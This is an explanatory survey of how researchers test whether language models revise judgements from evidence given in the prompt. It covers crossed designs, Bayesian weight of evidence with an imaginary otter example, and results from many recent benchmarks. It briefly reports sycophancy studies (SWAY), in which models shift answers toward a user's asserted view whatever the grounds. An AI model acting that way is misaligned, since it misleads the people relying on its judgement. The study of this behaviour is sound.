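# Do language models reason from the evidence they are given? Tests that pair hypotheses with supporting evidence and counter-evidence

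## How the test works: one hypothesis, evidence for it and evidence against it

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes new text in reply to a user's input, called the prompt. Prompts often contain information as well as a question, such as search results, a patient's notes or the findings of an experiment. Tests of how a model uses evidence measure whether its answer depends on that information.

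One way to run such a test is to ask a model to judge the same claim, called the hypothesis, in two prompts and compare its replies. One prompt contains supporting evidence, which makes the hypothesis more likely, and the other contains counter-evidence, which makes it less likely. Both are stated evidence, meaning information given in the prompt rather than learned in training. If the model reasons from this evidence, it should rate the hypothesis as more likely in the first case and less likely in the second, by roughly the right amount, and its explanation should change to match.

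The method grew out of research on fact-checking, commonsense inference and the psychology of probability, rather than from a single study. Researchers draw conflicting conclusions from its results. Some find that models follow the evidence, others that models stick to what they learned in training, and others that models accept whatever the prompt suggests. Still others argue that many recorded failures are scoring errors.

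### Why a correct answer is not enough

Suppose a prompt contains an encyclopedia entry on the actor Tim Roth and asks whether he is English. The model answers yes. The entry supports this correct answer, but the model very probably learned the same fact in training and would have answered yes without the entry. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, points out that accuracy scores also fail to distinguish other cases. A model can answer wrongly even when the prompt contains the necessary passage, or cite a useful passage without using it to reach an answer.

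How much of a score comes from memory varies widely between sets of questions. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) tested models on questions about Mexican regulations with and without the relevant passage. Accuracy was 97–100% with the passage and 16–36% without it, so most of the accuracy came from the passage. No model got an item right from memory and then wrong with the passage. On the wine questions in *OenoBench* (2026), by contrast, all 16 model configurations scored 26.6 to 39.6 points higher on questions answerable from memory than on questions that called for a source. A test that mixed the two kinds would measure knowledge of wine as well as reading. *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long documents, tried its 1,604 questions on three models without the documents and removed the 190 that at least two of them answered correctly.

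Programs can also get answers right without the evidence or much knowledge. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on only the claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that pairs each claim with text that supports it, refutes it or does not settle it. The classifier reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always guessing the most common label. The people who wrote false claims for the dataset often added a negation, so phrases such as "did not" and "failed to" helped predict the label. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in claims labeled "refutes".

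### Building the crossed design

A crossed design is a test that pairs every hypothesis with every kind of evidence, so that the tester can separate their effects. For example, walkers have seen otters on the upper Lorrin, an imaginary river, and the hypothesis is that the otters breed there. The model cannot have read about the Lorrin in training, though it will still have general expectations about otters.

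**Baseline.** The first prompt holds the question and no evidence. The reply, say a probability of 0.30, is the model's prior belief, and without it the later replies are hard to interpret. Xia gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with evidence, when one of them scores 0.10 without it and the other 0.50. Xia therefore reports a ratio:

(score with evidence − score without) ÷ (score with only the relevant passages − score without)

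The result is the share of the available benefit that the model recovered. It is not meaningful when the relevant passages alone do not raise the score.

A baseline score without the passage has limits. As *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) notes, a correct answer without the passage may come from general knowledge, a cue in the question or luck, so it does not prove that the model memorised the text. And where scores are similar with and without the passage, a correct answer is poor evidence that the model read it. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) addresses this problem by first asking each model 830 questions without evidence, then keeping only the ones that model answered wrongly. A later correct answer then probably came from the evidence, although the model may have known the answer and made a mistake on its one earlier attempt. This method also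 limits the test to questions that the model initially gets wrong.

The next two prompts should differ in as few words as possible. One adds supporting evidence, "A survey in May found fresh cub prints on the banks", and the other adds counter-evidence, "A survey in May found no cub prints on the banks". The source, length and tone stay the same, so a consistent difference between the replies comes from the finding.

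Any added text can change an answer, even if it is irrelevant. To measure this effect, a fourth prompt adds the irrelevant fact that the May survey counted the footbridges. The length of the text matters too. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* added neutral material to its incomplete-evidence condition until the word count was within 10% of the complete version.

A harder control uses text that is on topic but reports no finding, which may expose weaknesses that an unrelated passage might not. In *Experiments or Outcomes?*, Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro (2026) asked models whether scientific claims were feasible. The models saw each claim alone, then with descriptions of relevant experiments, with the outcomes of those experiments, or with both. Adding only the description should change accuracy little. GPT-5.1's accuracy went from 0.68 to 0.70, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.67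 to 0.53.

**Weak evidence.** A fifth prompt reports that a caller to a local radio station thought she saw a cub at dusk. This prompt helps detect compliance, which is movement towards whatever the prompt suggests, however good or bad the grounds. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tests the extreme case of bare assertion by adding phrases such as "It is certainly the case", which express confidence but contain no facts. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet answered 100 debate questions with evidence for the claim, evidence against it, or none, and with the same set of phrases each time. When the phrases favoured the claim, the model answered "yes" 42–43% of the time without evidence, 57–59% with supporting evidence and 28–32% with opposing evidence. Since the phrases did not vary, the shift came from the evidence. The prompt also walked the model through the opposite assumption before it answered,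 so the figures do not describe its unaided behaviour.

The last step pairs the same evidence with a competing hypothesis, that the otters only pass through. Cub prints that make the first hypothesis more likely should make this one less likely. A model that rates any claim higher when related text appears beside it will raise its ratings of both.

Schuster and colleagues built their replacement test on this principle. They took a claim with its evidence, such as "Tim Roth is an English actor" with a matching biography, and wrote a second pair, changing Roth's nationality to American in both the claim and the biography. Pairing each claim with each biography gives four items, two labelled "supports" and two labelled "refutes". Each claim appears once with each label, so a classifier that looks only at the claim can do no better than chance. The leading FEVER system's accuracy dropped from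 81.8% on the original data to 58.7% on the new test.

Testers can cross other features in the same way. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) gives the model Gemma 4 an official guideline and a more recent team update, one recommending "Agile" and the other "Waterfall". It swaps both the order of the documents and the words between them, so a preference for the first position or for a particular word cancels out over the four versions. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) crosses the kind of evidence with three levels of formality and with the stakes. For example, the same medical question concerns private study notes in one prompt and an emergency department's protocol in another. The paper samples every combination repeatedly because a model's answers vary from run to run.

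Crossing two sources can reveal differences that deleting one does not. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) studied reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that some models write before they answer. They prepared two versions of the evidence that led to different answers, had the model write a trace from each, and tested all four pairings of evidence and trace. The model either continued directly from its stored trace or received the trace in a fresh request. On one question set, deleting the trace lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b by 4.7 points in both set-ups. In the mismatched pairings, however, the answer followed the evidence in 24.0% of cases when the model continued from its trace and 78.0% when it received the trace in a fresh request.

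### Odds, likelihood ratio and weight of evidence

To judge whether an answer moved far enough, a tester needs a measure of how strong the evidence was. The usual one starts from odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

A probability of 0.30 gives odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 3 to 7.

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

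likelihood ratio = P(evidence, given that the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(evidence, given that it is false)

A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and irrelevant text has a ratio of exactly 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then takes a simple form:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds, and the amount the evidence adds to it is the weight of evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) measure this weight in decibans, an idea they draw from a 1950 book by the statistician I. J. Good. The weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so 10 decibans multiply the odds by ten. The models they test see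 a biological hypothesis, state a probability with no evidence, and then state a new one after each experimental result. The change in log-odds at each step is the weight the model in effect gave to that result. A tester who also knows the likelihood ratio can compare this weight with the correct one.

### The otters in figures

Suppose surveys of this kind find cub prints on six out of seven rivers where otters breed, and on one out of seven where they only pass through. The likelihood ratio for finding prints is 6/7 divided by 1/7, which is 6. The ratio for finding none is 1/7 divided by 6/7, which is 1/6. This example is deliberately symmetrical, but real surveys seldom are. If this one found prints on only half of the rivers where otters breed, finding none would be much weaker counter-evidence.

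The prior is 0.30, so the odds start at 3/7.

- With prints, the odds become 3/7 × 6 = 18/7, and the probability is 18/25, or 0.72.
- Without prints, the odds become 3/7 × 1/6 = 1/14, and the probability is 1/15, or about 0.07.

These targets depend on Bayesian assumptions about what the model takes as given. The table compares them with the answers of two other imaginary models, one that sticks to its prior and one that is compliant. The radio caller's report has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. The angler's report is weak counter-evidence, with a ratio of 1/1.2, because he visits only once a month and has never seen a cub.

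| Text in the prompt | Likelihood ratio | Warranted answer | Model bound to its prior | Compliant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | – | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Survey found cub prints | 6 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Survey found none | 1/6 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Radio caller | 1.2 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Occasional angler | 1/1.2 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Survey counted footbridges | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

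On the two survey findings, the compliant model gives the same answers as a perfect reasoner. Its flaw shows only with the caller and the angler, because it moves just as far for them as for a systematic survey. The model bound to its prior moves in the right direction both times, so a tester who scored only direction would pass it. But its answer of 0.32 gives the survey a weight of about 0.4 decibans, when the correct weight was 7.8.

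Log-odds also show that the two findings have exactly the same weight, which plain probability obscures. In plain probability, the prints raise the warranted answer by 0.42 and their absence lowers it by only 0.23, because the answer starts closer to 0 than to 1. A reader could mistake that difference for a reluctance to accept counter-evidence. Yes-or-no answers lose still more information. The reply would change to "yes" with prints but stay at "no" without them, so the effect of the counter-evidence would not be recorded.

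The tester can also check the model's consistency by asking about the rival hypothesis. If the otters must either breed on the river or pass through, the warranted answers for "pass through" are 0.70 at baseline, 0.28 with prints and 0.93 without them. A model that answers 0.72 to both hypotheses after reading about the prints has contradicted itself, because the two probabilities must sum to 1. The tester can detect this without knowing any likelihood ratio.

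### Scoring the answer and scoring the explanation

Most tests require reasons as well as an answer, and the two need separate scores. After the survey finds no prints, a model might lower its answer to 0.07, as the evidence warrants, but explain the answer by saying that otters need large territories rather than by citing the survey. Another model might describe the survey correctly, call it strong evidence against breeding, and still answer 0.28. A combined score would rate both replies as half right, even though they need different remedies.

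In this design, scoring an explanation takes more judgement than scoring an answer, which only requires comparing numbers across prompts. Mohammadi and colleagues score the verdict for accuracy and compare the model's justification with a reference explanation by counting shared words. They use the word count only as a sign that the content has shifted, not as a measure of sound reasoning. This caution is justified because "the survey found cub prints" and "the survey found no cub prints" share nearly every word but report opposite findings. A usable score has to record whether the explanation mentions the evidence and whether it treats that evidence as counting for or against the hypothesis. Even an explanation that gets both right may not name what the answer depended on.

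### Evidence as a fact and evidence as a condition

A prompt can state the evidence as a fact: "A survey found cub prints. How likely is it that the otters breed there?" It can also state it as a condition: "If a survey found cub prints, how likely is it that the otters breed there?" On the orthodox Bayesian view, both questions should get the same answer, here 0.72. But *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) reports three experiments in which supposing that something was true changed people's judgements less than learning that it was true. Models learn from human writing, so a smaller update after "if" could be a response to the wording rather than neglect of the evidence.

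The two forms also differ in how much room they leave for doubt. *Hypothetical revision and matter-of-fact supposition* observes that an agent may reject evidence, whereas rejecting a supposition hardly makes sense. If a model reads "a survey found cub prints" and answers 0.45, its answer may reflect doubt that the survey took place. The conditional form removes that doubt, which makes the arithmetic cleaner, but it doesn't test whether the model accepts information presented as true.

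Conditions can also be indicative or subjunctive, a distinction that *Four Approaches to Supposition*, by Eva, Shear and Fitelson, sets out in detail. The philosopher James Joyce gives a well-known example: if Shakespeare did not write *Hamlet*, someone else did, but if he had not written it, there would probably be no *Hamlet*. With the first condition, we revise our view of the actual world, and with the second we imagine a different one. A test of evidence needs the first kind, so "if the survey found prints" is safer than "if the survey had found prints".

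Small changes of wording can change the question. One prompt in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) asks a model to suppose that Nicole sunbathes on the beach and then to rate how likely she is to get sunburned. Another asks for the probability of the whole sentence "If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then she will get sunburned". A model could take the second as a question about the link between sunbathing and sunburn. A tester who used one form for supporting evidence and the other for counter-evidence could not tell whether a difference in the answers came from the evidence or from the phrasing.

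### Forerunners

Philosophers and early AI researchers studied this pattern as defeasible inference, in which new information can weaken or overturn a reasonable conclusion. If a drinking glass fell, for example, it probably broke, but that becomes less likely if we learn that it landed on a pile of laundry. *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) turned this pattern into a large dataset for language models. Each item has a hypothesis, usually with a premise, and an added sentence. The added sentence is a "strengthener" if a person would find the hypothesis more likely after reading it, and a "weakener" if less likely.

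The task was to label the added sentence as a strengthener or a weakener, so it tested the direction of the sentence's effect on the hypothesis, not the size. On one part of the data, a trained model scored 81.6%, close to the human score of 83.6%. But a version given only the added sentence, without the premise or hypothesis, still scored 65.1%, compared with 50.3% for always guessing the more common label. Some labels could therefore be guessed from the wording alone, as in FEVER. The dataset also shows that counter-evidence is harder to write than support. When other people checked the sentences in that part, they recognised 89.7% of the strengtheners but only 77.2% of the weakeners. Without this check, a tester may fault a model for responding weakly to counter-evidence that was itself weak. Researchers still use the format. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) illustrates it with a group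 of people around a table. They seem to be in a work meeting, but this becomes unlikely once the reader learns that they are toddlers.

The test also draws on fact-checking research. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) built the VitaminC dataset from more than 100,000 Wikipedia revisions that reflect changes in facts. The text before and after a revision is nearly identical, but only one version supports a given claim. This contrastive evidence gives a model little basis for its verdict except the altered fact. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) applies the same method to FEVER, keeping a claim fixed while swapping the evidence. Classifiers that could see the claim reached about 84% accuracy on the ordinary task, but after the swap their verdicts tended to stay with the original claim.

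## The case that models follow stated evidence

On the most favourable reading of these tests, models change their answers in the right direction when the stated evidence changes, and irrelevant changes have little effect. Models may still adjust too much or too little, but their answers depend on what the prompt reports. Researchers have tested this by stating evidence for or against a claim, and by deleting evidence and measuring how the answer it supported changes.

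### Evidence on either side of a claim

The biology test by Igoe and colleagues is the broadest recent test of whether models revise their stated probabilities in the right direction. Models revise a probability after each experimental result. A typical hypothesis is that a drug raises the activity of a particular gene in a line of cancer cells, and the evidence consists of published results on related drugs, genes and cell lines. The models judged 256 hypotheses in each of three fields, with up to sixteen results per hypothesis. A result counted as support if a related drug significantly raised the gene's activity, as counter-evidence if the drug significantly lowered it, and as inconclusive if the drug had no significant effect.

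On average, every model, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the probability it gave a hypothesis after supporting results and lowered it after counter-evidence. One of the three fields, the study of genetic associations, had no counter-evidence. Inconclusive results changed these probabilities only a little, even though they name similar drugs and genes in the same format as supporting results. A model that merely reacted to related text would have changed its probability after both. These are averages over thousands of updates, so many individual updates could still have gone in the wrong direction. The updates were also larger than the outcomes justified.

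Bhalla and Gligorić came to the question from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift towards the user's stated view whatever its merits. Their score, S, compares how often a model answers "yes" after a phrase that favours "yes" and after a phrase that favours "no":

S = log₁₀ [(P(yes, after a phrase for "yes") + τ) ÷ (P(yes, after a phrase for "no") + τ)]

Each P is the share of prompts on which the model answers "yes", and τ, set to one millionth, prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the phrase makes no difference, and a score of 1 means the model answers "yes" ten times as often after the phrase as after its negation. On DebateQA, a set of contested yes-or-no questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.18 for the phrases "It is certainly the case" and "It is certainly not the case". This means it answered "yes" about 15 times as often after the first phrase as after the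 second.

A low score is ambiguous, because a model that ignored everything the user wrote would also score 0. The experiment that varied the evidence but kept the phrases the same tested for this. Claude Sonnet itself wrote the evidence for each question, one paragraph of facts in favour and one against. For the question of whether the United States should continue fracking, the paragraph in favour mentioned energy exports, jobs and the replacement of coal by gas, and the paragraph against mentioned earthquakes in Oklahoma, contaminated groundwater and methane.

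The answers followed the evidence whether the phrases favoured or opposed the claim. The phrases themselves hardly changed the answers. S stayed close to zero with and without evidence, dropping slightly below zero with the opposing paragraph.

However, Bhalla and Gligorić tested only one of their six models in this way, and only with the prompt that walks it through the opposite assumption. That prompt had lowered S from values such as 1.18 to near zero. The evidence also came from a model's own knowledge, and a perfect reasoner that had already weighed the facts about fracking would not change its answer on reading them again. Some of the shift may therefore come from having one side's facts in view, which is a way of depending on the prompt but not quite the same as learning from it.

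### Taking the evidence away

A removal test deletes the supporting passage from a prompt. If the answer depended on the passage, the model should become less confident or change its answer. The control is an irrelevant edit, such as deleting a passage unrelated to the question.

The clearest figures come from *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026), which tested a family of decision models that choose among listed options and assign each a probability. The tests removed one supporting sentence for claims from HoVer, a fact-checking dataset, and one supporting paragraph for questions from HotpotQA, whose answers draw on more than one passage. The probability of the supported answer fell in 90–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the mean fall was between 0.29 and 0.61. Adding an irrelevant sentence or removing an irrelevant paragraph changed the probability by less than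 0.015 on average.

The control figure averages rises and falls, so individual answers may have moved more than that average. Adding the irrelevant sentence also made the prompt longer, whereas removing a supporting sentence made it shorter. More importantly, Zhuang and colleagues had trained these models specifically to make this kind of decision. They kept the test items out of the training data, but a general-purpose chatbot might still behave differently.

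The same paper has a stricter test of whether models change their answers correctly when the facts change slightly. Each pair of cases differs in one detail that changes the correct decision, and a model gets credit only if it gets both cases right. In one set of cases, a written policy determines whether to approve a request to export data. The largest model, which could write out its reasoning when it was unsure, got 86.9% of these pairs right.

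In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) gave GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, five passages for each of 100 HotpotQA questions. They then altered one passage, preferably one that the model had cited and that supported the correct answer. Accuracy fell from 0.69 with the original passages to 0.48 when they removed the chosen passage, and to 0.49 when they replaced it with one on a related topic that did not support the answer. Duplicating the passage left accuracy at 0.67, which is close to what a good reasoner would do, since repetition adds no information. A smaller general-purpose model, Qwen-3 8B, showed the same pattern, with accuracy of 0.585 both before and after duplication but 0.285 after removal. These falls are probably larger than they would be for a randomly chosen supporting passage, because the tests favoured passages that the model had cited.

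One question was about the population of the county that contains Brown State Fishing Lake. With the passage on Brown County, the model correctly answered 9,984 and reported a confidence of 0.9. Without the passage, it answered "Unknown" and reported a confidence of 0.

Evidence can also be redundant. On 51 questions with at least two supporting passages, removing either one lowered Qwen's score for word overlap with the correct answer by about 0.2, and removing both lowered it by 0.49. On seven of the questions, removing either passage alone left the answer unchanged, but removing both made it wrong. A tester who removed only one passage on these seven questions would have wrongly concluded that the model did not use it.

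Deleting evidence can affect a model's scores for the first word of its reply even when its answer stays the same. Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, deleted a key sentence from a prompt and, separately, a sentence of the same length that was not evidence. In 63–78% of these pairs, small open models gave the same answer after both deletions as they had before, which at first seems to count against the view that models follow stated evidence. But in 83% of the pairs with unchanged answers, the pattern of scores across all possible first words shifted more after the key sentence was deleted than after the other sentence was.

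They illustrate this with a travel guide to the United States that tells drivers to keep right. If this sentence is removed, a model may still answer "the right" by default, even though its relative scores for the other answers have changed. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that a model ignored the passage. But this gives only limited support to the view that models follow stated evidence, because the shift in scores shows that the sentence had an effect but doesn't show that it was in the right direction. The user would also have seen the same answer without the sentence.

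### Finding the evidence and understanding it

A model that answers wrongly with the evidence in front of it may have overlooked the evidence or misread it. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, tried to separate these two causes. They took 300 items from each of five datasets in which people had marked the passages that justify the correct answer. They gave the models the whole document, the document with the evidence pointed out, the evidence alone, or the document with the evidence removed. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent.

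| Dataset | Document | Document, evidence pointed out | Evidence only | Document, evidence cut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 89 | 89 | 83 | 66 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 84 | 95 | 91 | 63 |
| WikiAttack (personal attacks in comments) | 78 | 81 | 92 | 53 |
| Evidence Inference (comparisons of treatments) | 81 | 91 | 92 | 72 |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 73 | 95 | 85 | 68 |

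Removing the evidence gave the lowest accuracy on every dataset for both models tested, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Accuracy was 17 to 36 points lower than when the evidence was pointed out. A few marked sentences, without the rest of the document, were usually enough for a good answer. On WikiAttack they worked better than the full comment, perhaps because the rest of the comment distracted the models.

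Some of that advantage may be artificial. In WikiAttack, people marked evidence only in comments they judged to be attacks, so a model could infer the answer from the presence of a marked passage alone.

Elbakian and Carton also looked at items where the model, asked to quote its evidence before answering, missed much of the evidence that people had marked. For some of these items the marked evidence was necessary, because the model answered wrongly when it was removed. When the researchers supplied the evidence for these items, GPT-4 answered 104 of 132 correctly across the five datasets, and Gemini answered 130 of 159. This suggests that the models mostly had trouble finding the evidence in these items.

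WikiAttack is an exception. In 72 of GPT-4's 77 errors there, the model had already quoted much of the marked evidence, and in 46 of those it was still wrong after the researchers pointed the evidence out. It may have misjudged the comments or drawn the line between rudeness and attack differently from the annotators. Both models are old, and the finding needs to be replicated on current ones.

### Experiments without their results

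The findings that fit this view least well come from the feasibility test by Mohammadi and colleagues. They extracted up to ten descriptions of experiments and up to five outcomes from the paper behind each scientific claim, then showed the models all of this material, a random half of it, or none. The table gives accuracy on Matter-of-Fact, a set of feasible and infeasible materials-science claims.

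| Model | Claim alone | Half the experiments | All the experiments | Half the outcomes | All the outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

All five models did worse with half of the experiment descriptions than with all of them. The figures vary by 0.03 to 0.05 between runs, so GPT-5.1's differences could be noise, but the other four models' drops are too large for that. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19 points and ended slightly below the score expected from random guessing on an evenly split set.

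An unlucky choice of half can mislead anyone on a single claim, but it does not explain this result. Over many claims, a reasoner who gives each piece of information its proper weight should not expect to do worse for having read more.

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that outcomes help more reliably than descriptions. Their figures support that comparison, but the outcomes helped little. Providing all the outcomes changed accuracy by between −2 and +4 points. All five models scored lower with the outcomes than without them on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for guessing. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both fell from 0.42 to 0.33. Adding the descriptions to the outcomes brought no further gain.

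Results on a second dataset, REASONS, suggest why the descriptions hurt accuracy. Every claim in REASONS has support in the literature, so the correct answer is always "feasible". The full set of descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 0.79 to 0.98 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.77 to 0.91, whereas the same kind of text lowered accuracy when some claims were not feasible. Both results would follow if the models answered "feasible" more readily whenever they saw scientific text related to the claim, and compliance would produce the same behavior.

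This weakens one half of the view more than the other. Text that reported no finding changed most of these models' answers a good deal, but that does not show that models move in the wrong direction when the prompt does report one.

### How defenders of the view can answer

The most natural reply is a narrower claim, that models follow findings but read too much into text that has none. The inconclusive results in the study by Igoe and colleagues fit this claim, because each reported a measurement and the models barely changed their judgments. When a text only describes an experiment, the model has to guess the outcome. Guessing that the experiment succeeded has some basis, since researchers tend to test ideas they think will work. On this account, the models gave too much weight to a weak clue, which is still a serious error for anyone who gives a model a paper's methods section and asks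 whether the paper's claim is true.

Defenders can also object to the answer format. Mohammadi and colleagues required one of two labels, and told the models to pick the better-supported one even when the evidence was insufficient or conflicting. A model whose probability for "feasible" moved from 0.48 to 0.52 would change its label, and this would be scored as a complete reversal. Asking the models for probabilities would show whether the descriptions caused large shifts or many small ones. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because it was the same in every condition and accuracy held up when the models saw outcomes.

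The weak results with outcomes may have a different cause. The five models, which come from three developers, ranged from 0.60 to 0.68 without evidence, and this range narrowed to 0.64 to 0.66 with all the outcomes. One explanation is that the outcomes largely determined the answers, and that the extracted outcomes or the dataset's labels limited the scores. The researchers checked only a sample of the extraction by hand. If the models mostly missed the same claims, checking those claims could reveal faulty labels or missing results.

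How evidence is presented also affects whether models use it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tested models on cases in which the sources had different histories of reliability, then swapped the histories and measured how far the answers changed. When the histories appeared only within a narrative, the swap changed Qwen3.5-27B's answers by 1.0 percentage point. When the prompt also restated them explicitly at the point of judgement, the swap changed the answers by 25.6 points. For Qwen3.6-27B, the effect rose from 4.6 to 13.6 points. So a model may be able to use a piece of evidence but fail to do so in the form in which it first appears. This explains some failures, but it also means that models do not always follow evidence as stated.

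Models now produce computer-checked proofs of major theorems, so a failed evidence test does not show that a model is generally unable to derive conclusions from premises. But in a proof the premises are fixed and each step is either valid or invalid, whereas a model that reads half of a paper's experiments has to judge how much weight to give them.

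## The case that models hold to what they already believe

The opposing view is that models give too little weight to evidence against an answer they already favour. That answer may come from training or from something the model wrote a few lines earlier. Three kinds of failure support this view. A model may revise its answer too little after reading counter-evidence, fail to look for counter-evidence when it could, or answer from intuition when the facts point the other way. Each needs its own test, because a model could revise its answer correctly after every finding it reads and still run only experiments that are likely to support its answer.

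### Weak revision when counter-evidence arrives

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models on defeasible inference. A program generates the items by building a graph that links invented things to properties through general rules, then turning each link into a sentence. An item might state that the zibber is a tool, that tools are generally made of titanium, and that things made of titanium are generally kept indoors. The model is asked whether the zibber is kept indoors and answers "yes", "no" or "unknown". It then receives one new fact at a time and answers again after each. Some facts support the conclusion, some break a link in the chain, and some are irrelevant. The program works out the correct answer at every step from the graph, so no person has to label anything.

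Invented words such as "zibber" stop the model from answering from memory. The prior belief in this test is therefore the model's own previous answer, not something it learned in training.

There are two main types of item. In default reasoning, the rules form a chain, as with the zibber. In inheritance reasoning, properties pass down a hierarchy of categories unless something blocks them. In the branching version of inheritance reasoning, the model must also ignore facts about other branches. The full set has 900 conversations and 18,390 questions.

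The main measure is the bias gap. It covers only the steps at which the model's last answer was "yes":

bias gap = accuracy after a fact that strengthens the hypothesis − accuracy after a fact that weakens it

A second measure, the anchoring rate, looks at the whole series of facts. It covers the cases in which the correct answer changed between the start and the end:

anchoring rate = cases in which the model ended on its first answer and was wrong ÷ all cases in which the correct answer changed

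The table gives results for default reasoning. The first two columns of figures and the anchoring rate are in per cent.

| Model | Correct after a strengthening fact | Correct after a weakening fact | Bias gap | Anchoring rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 3.5 | 0.935 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 30.7 | 0.670 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1 | 20.3 | 0.668 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7 | 14.9 | 0.548 | 18.9 |
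| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4 | 90.7 | 0.088 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning mode | 88.1 | 87.3 | 0.008 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-4-MoE | 95.4 | 96.1 | −0.007 | 3.5 |

GPT-5.1's scores are close to those of a program that never changes its answer. Sadhu and colleagues found a statistically significant gap in 17 of the 19 combinations of model and task type they could test, though one of these gaps, 0.008 for Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode, is too small to matter. The gap also depends heavily on the task, and models can differ on the same task. On inheritance reasoning, GPT-5.1's gap was 0.246 and GPT-5-mini's was 0.003.

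In default reasoning, each new fact comes with a second question, about whether the fact strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or had no effect. To test whether question order mattered, Sadhu and colleagues put the second question first for six of the models. Gemma-4-MoE's gap rose from −0.007 to 0.259, so they treat its near-zero score as an artefact of the original order. Qwen3-32B's gap rose from 0.670 to 0.816, while Gemma-4-31B's hardly changed. Question order therefore does not explain the bias in general. But there is no reason to prefer either order for Gemma-4-MoE, so the safest conclusion is that its bias depends on which question comes first.

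The same check weakened the finding that some models seemed to understand counter-evidence without acting on it. In the original order, GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the weakening facts, but answered correctly about the hypothesis after only 20.3% of them. When the label came first, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy at labelling these facts fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and most of the other models' accuracy fell too. Much of their apparent understanding had come from answering the question about the hypothesis first. GPT-5-mini was not among the six models in this check, so this may or may not be true of it.

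The scoring may exaggerate the gap. If the model is told that the zibber is not made of titanium, the chain breaks and the answer key counts "no" as correct. But the zibber could be kept indoors for some other reason, so "unknown" is a defensible answer, yet the bias gap counts it as a failure to revise. This may partly explain the large gap for GPT-5-mini, which almost never ended on its first answer when the correct answer had changed. It is a less likely explanation for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B, which ended on their first answer in nearly half of these cases.

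The bias gap also lacks one condition of a crossed design, in which the model has answered "no" and then reads a fact that restores the conclusion. Without that condition, the gap can't distinguish a model that tends to keep its belief from one that tends to answer "yes". A large gap also doesn't always mean that a model holds to its beliefs. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap on inheritance reasoning, 0.484, but on the easier branching items it switched to a wrong answer after 36.2% of the irrelevant facts.

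*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) studied revision with more realistic material. In one of its 27 datasets, the model has to identify the hacking group behind a series of attacks. It receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns, such as the group's motives, techniques and earlier incidents, and names one group after each turn. The study tested eight models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, on 50 cases each.

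In 78.5% of these 400 runs, the model named the same group at every turn. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a correct final one, and two went from correct to wrong. Keeping an answer is a fault only if the answer is wrong, and most of these were. Final accuracy ranged from 0% to 44% across the models, with 79 correct answers in total, so the model must have named the same wrong group at every turn in at least 240 runs.

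This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the later evidence about the case was not designed to count against the model's first answer. A model that knows little about hacking groups might also give the same wrong answer after seeing all the evidence at once. Salimi and colleagues could have tested this by supplying everything together in a fresh conversation. Instead, every earlier answer remained in the conversation, and the experiment by Li, Shi and Li with mismatched reasoning traces suggests that a model's own earlier text can draw it away from the evidence.

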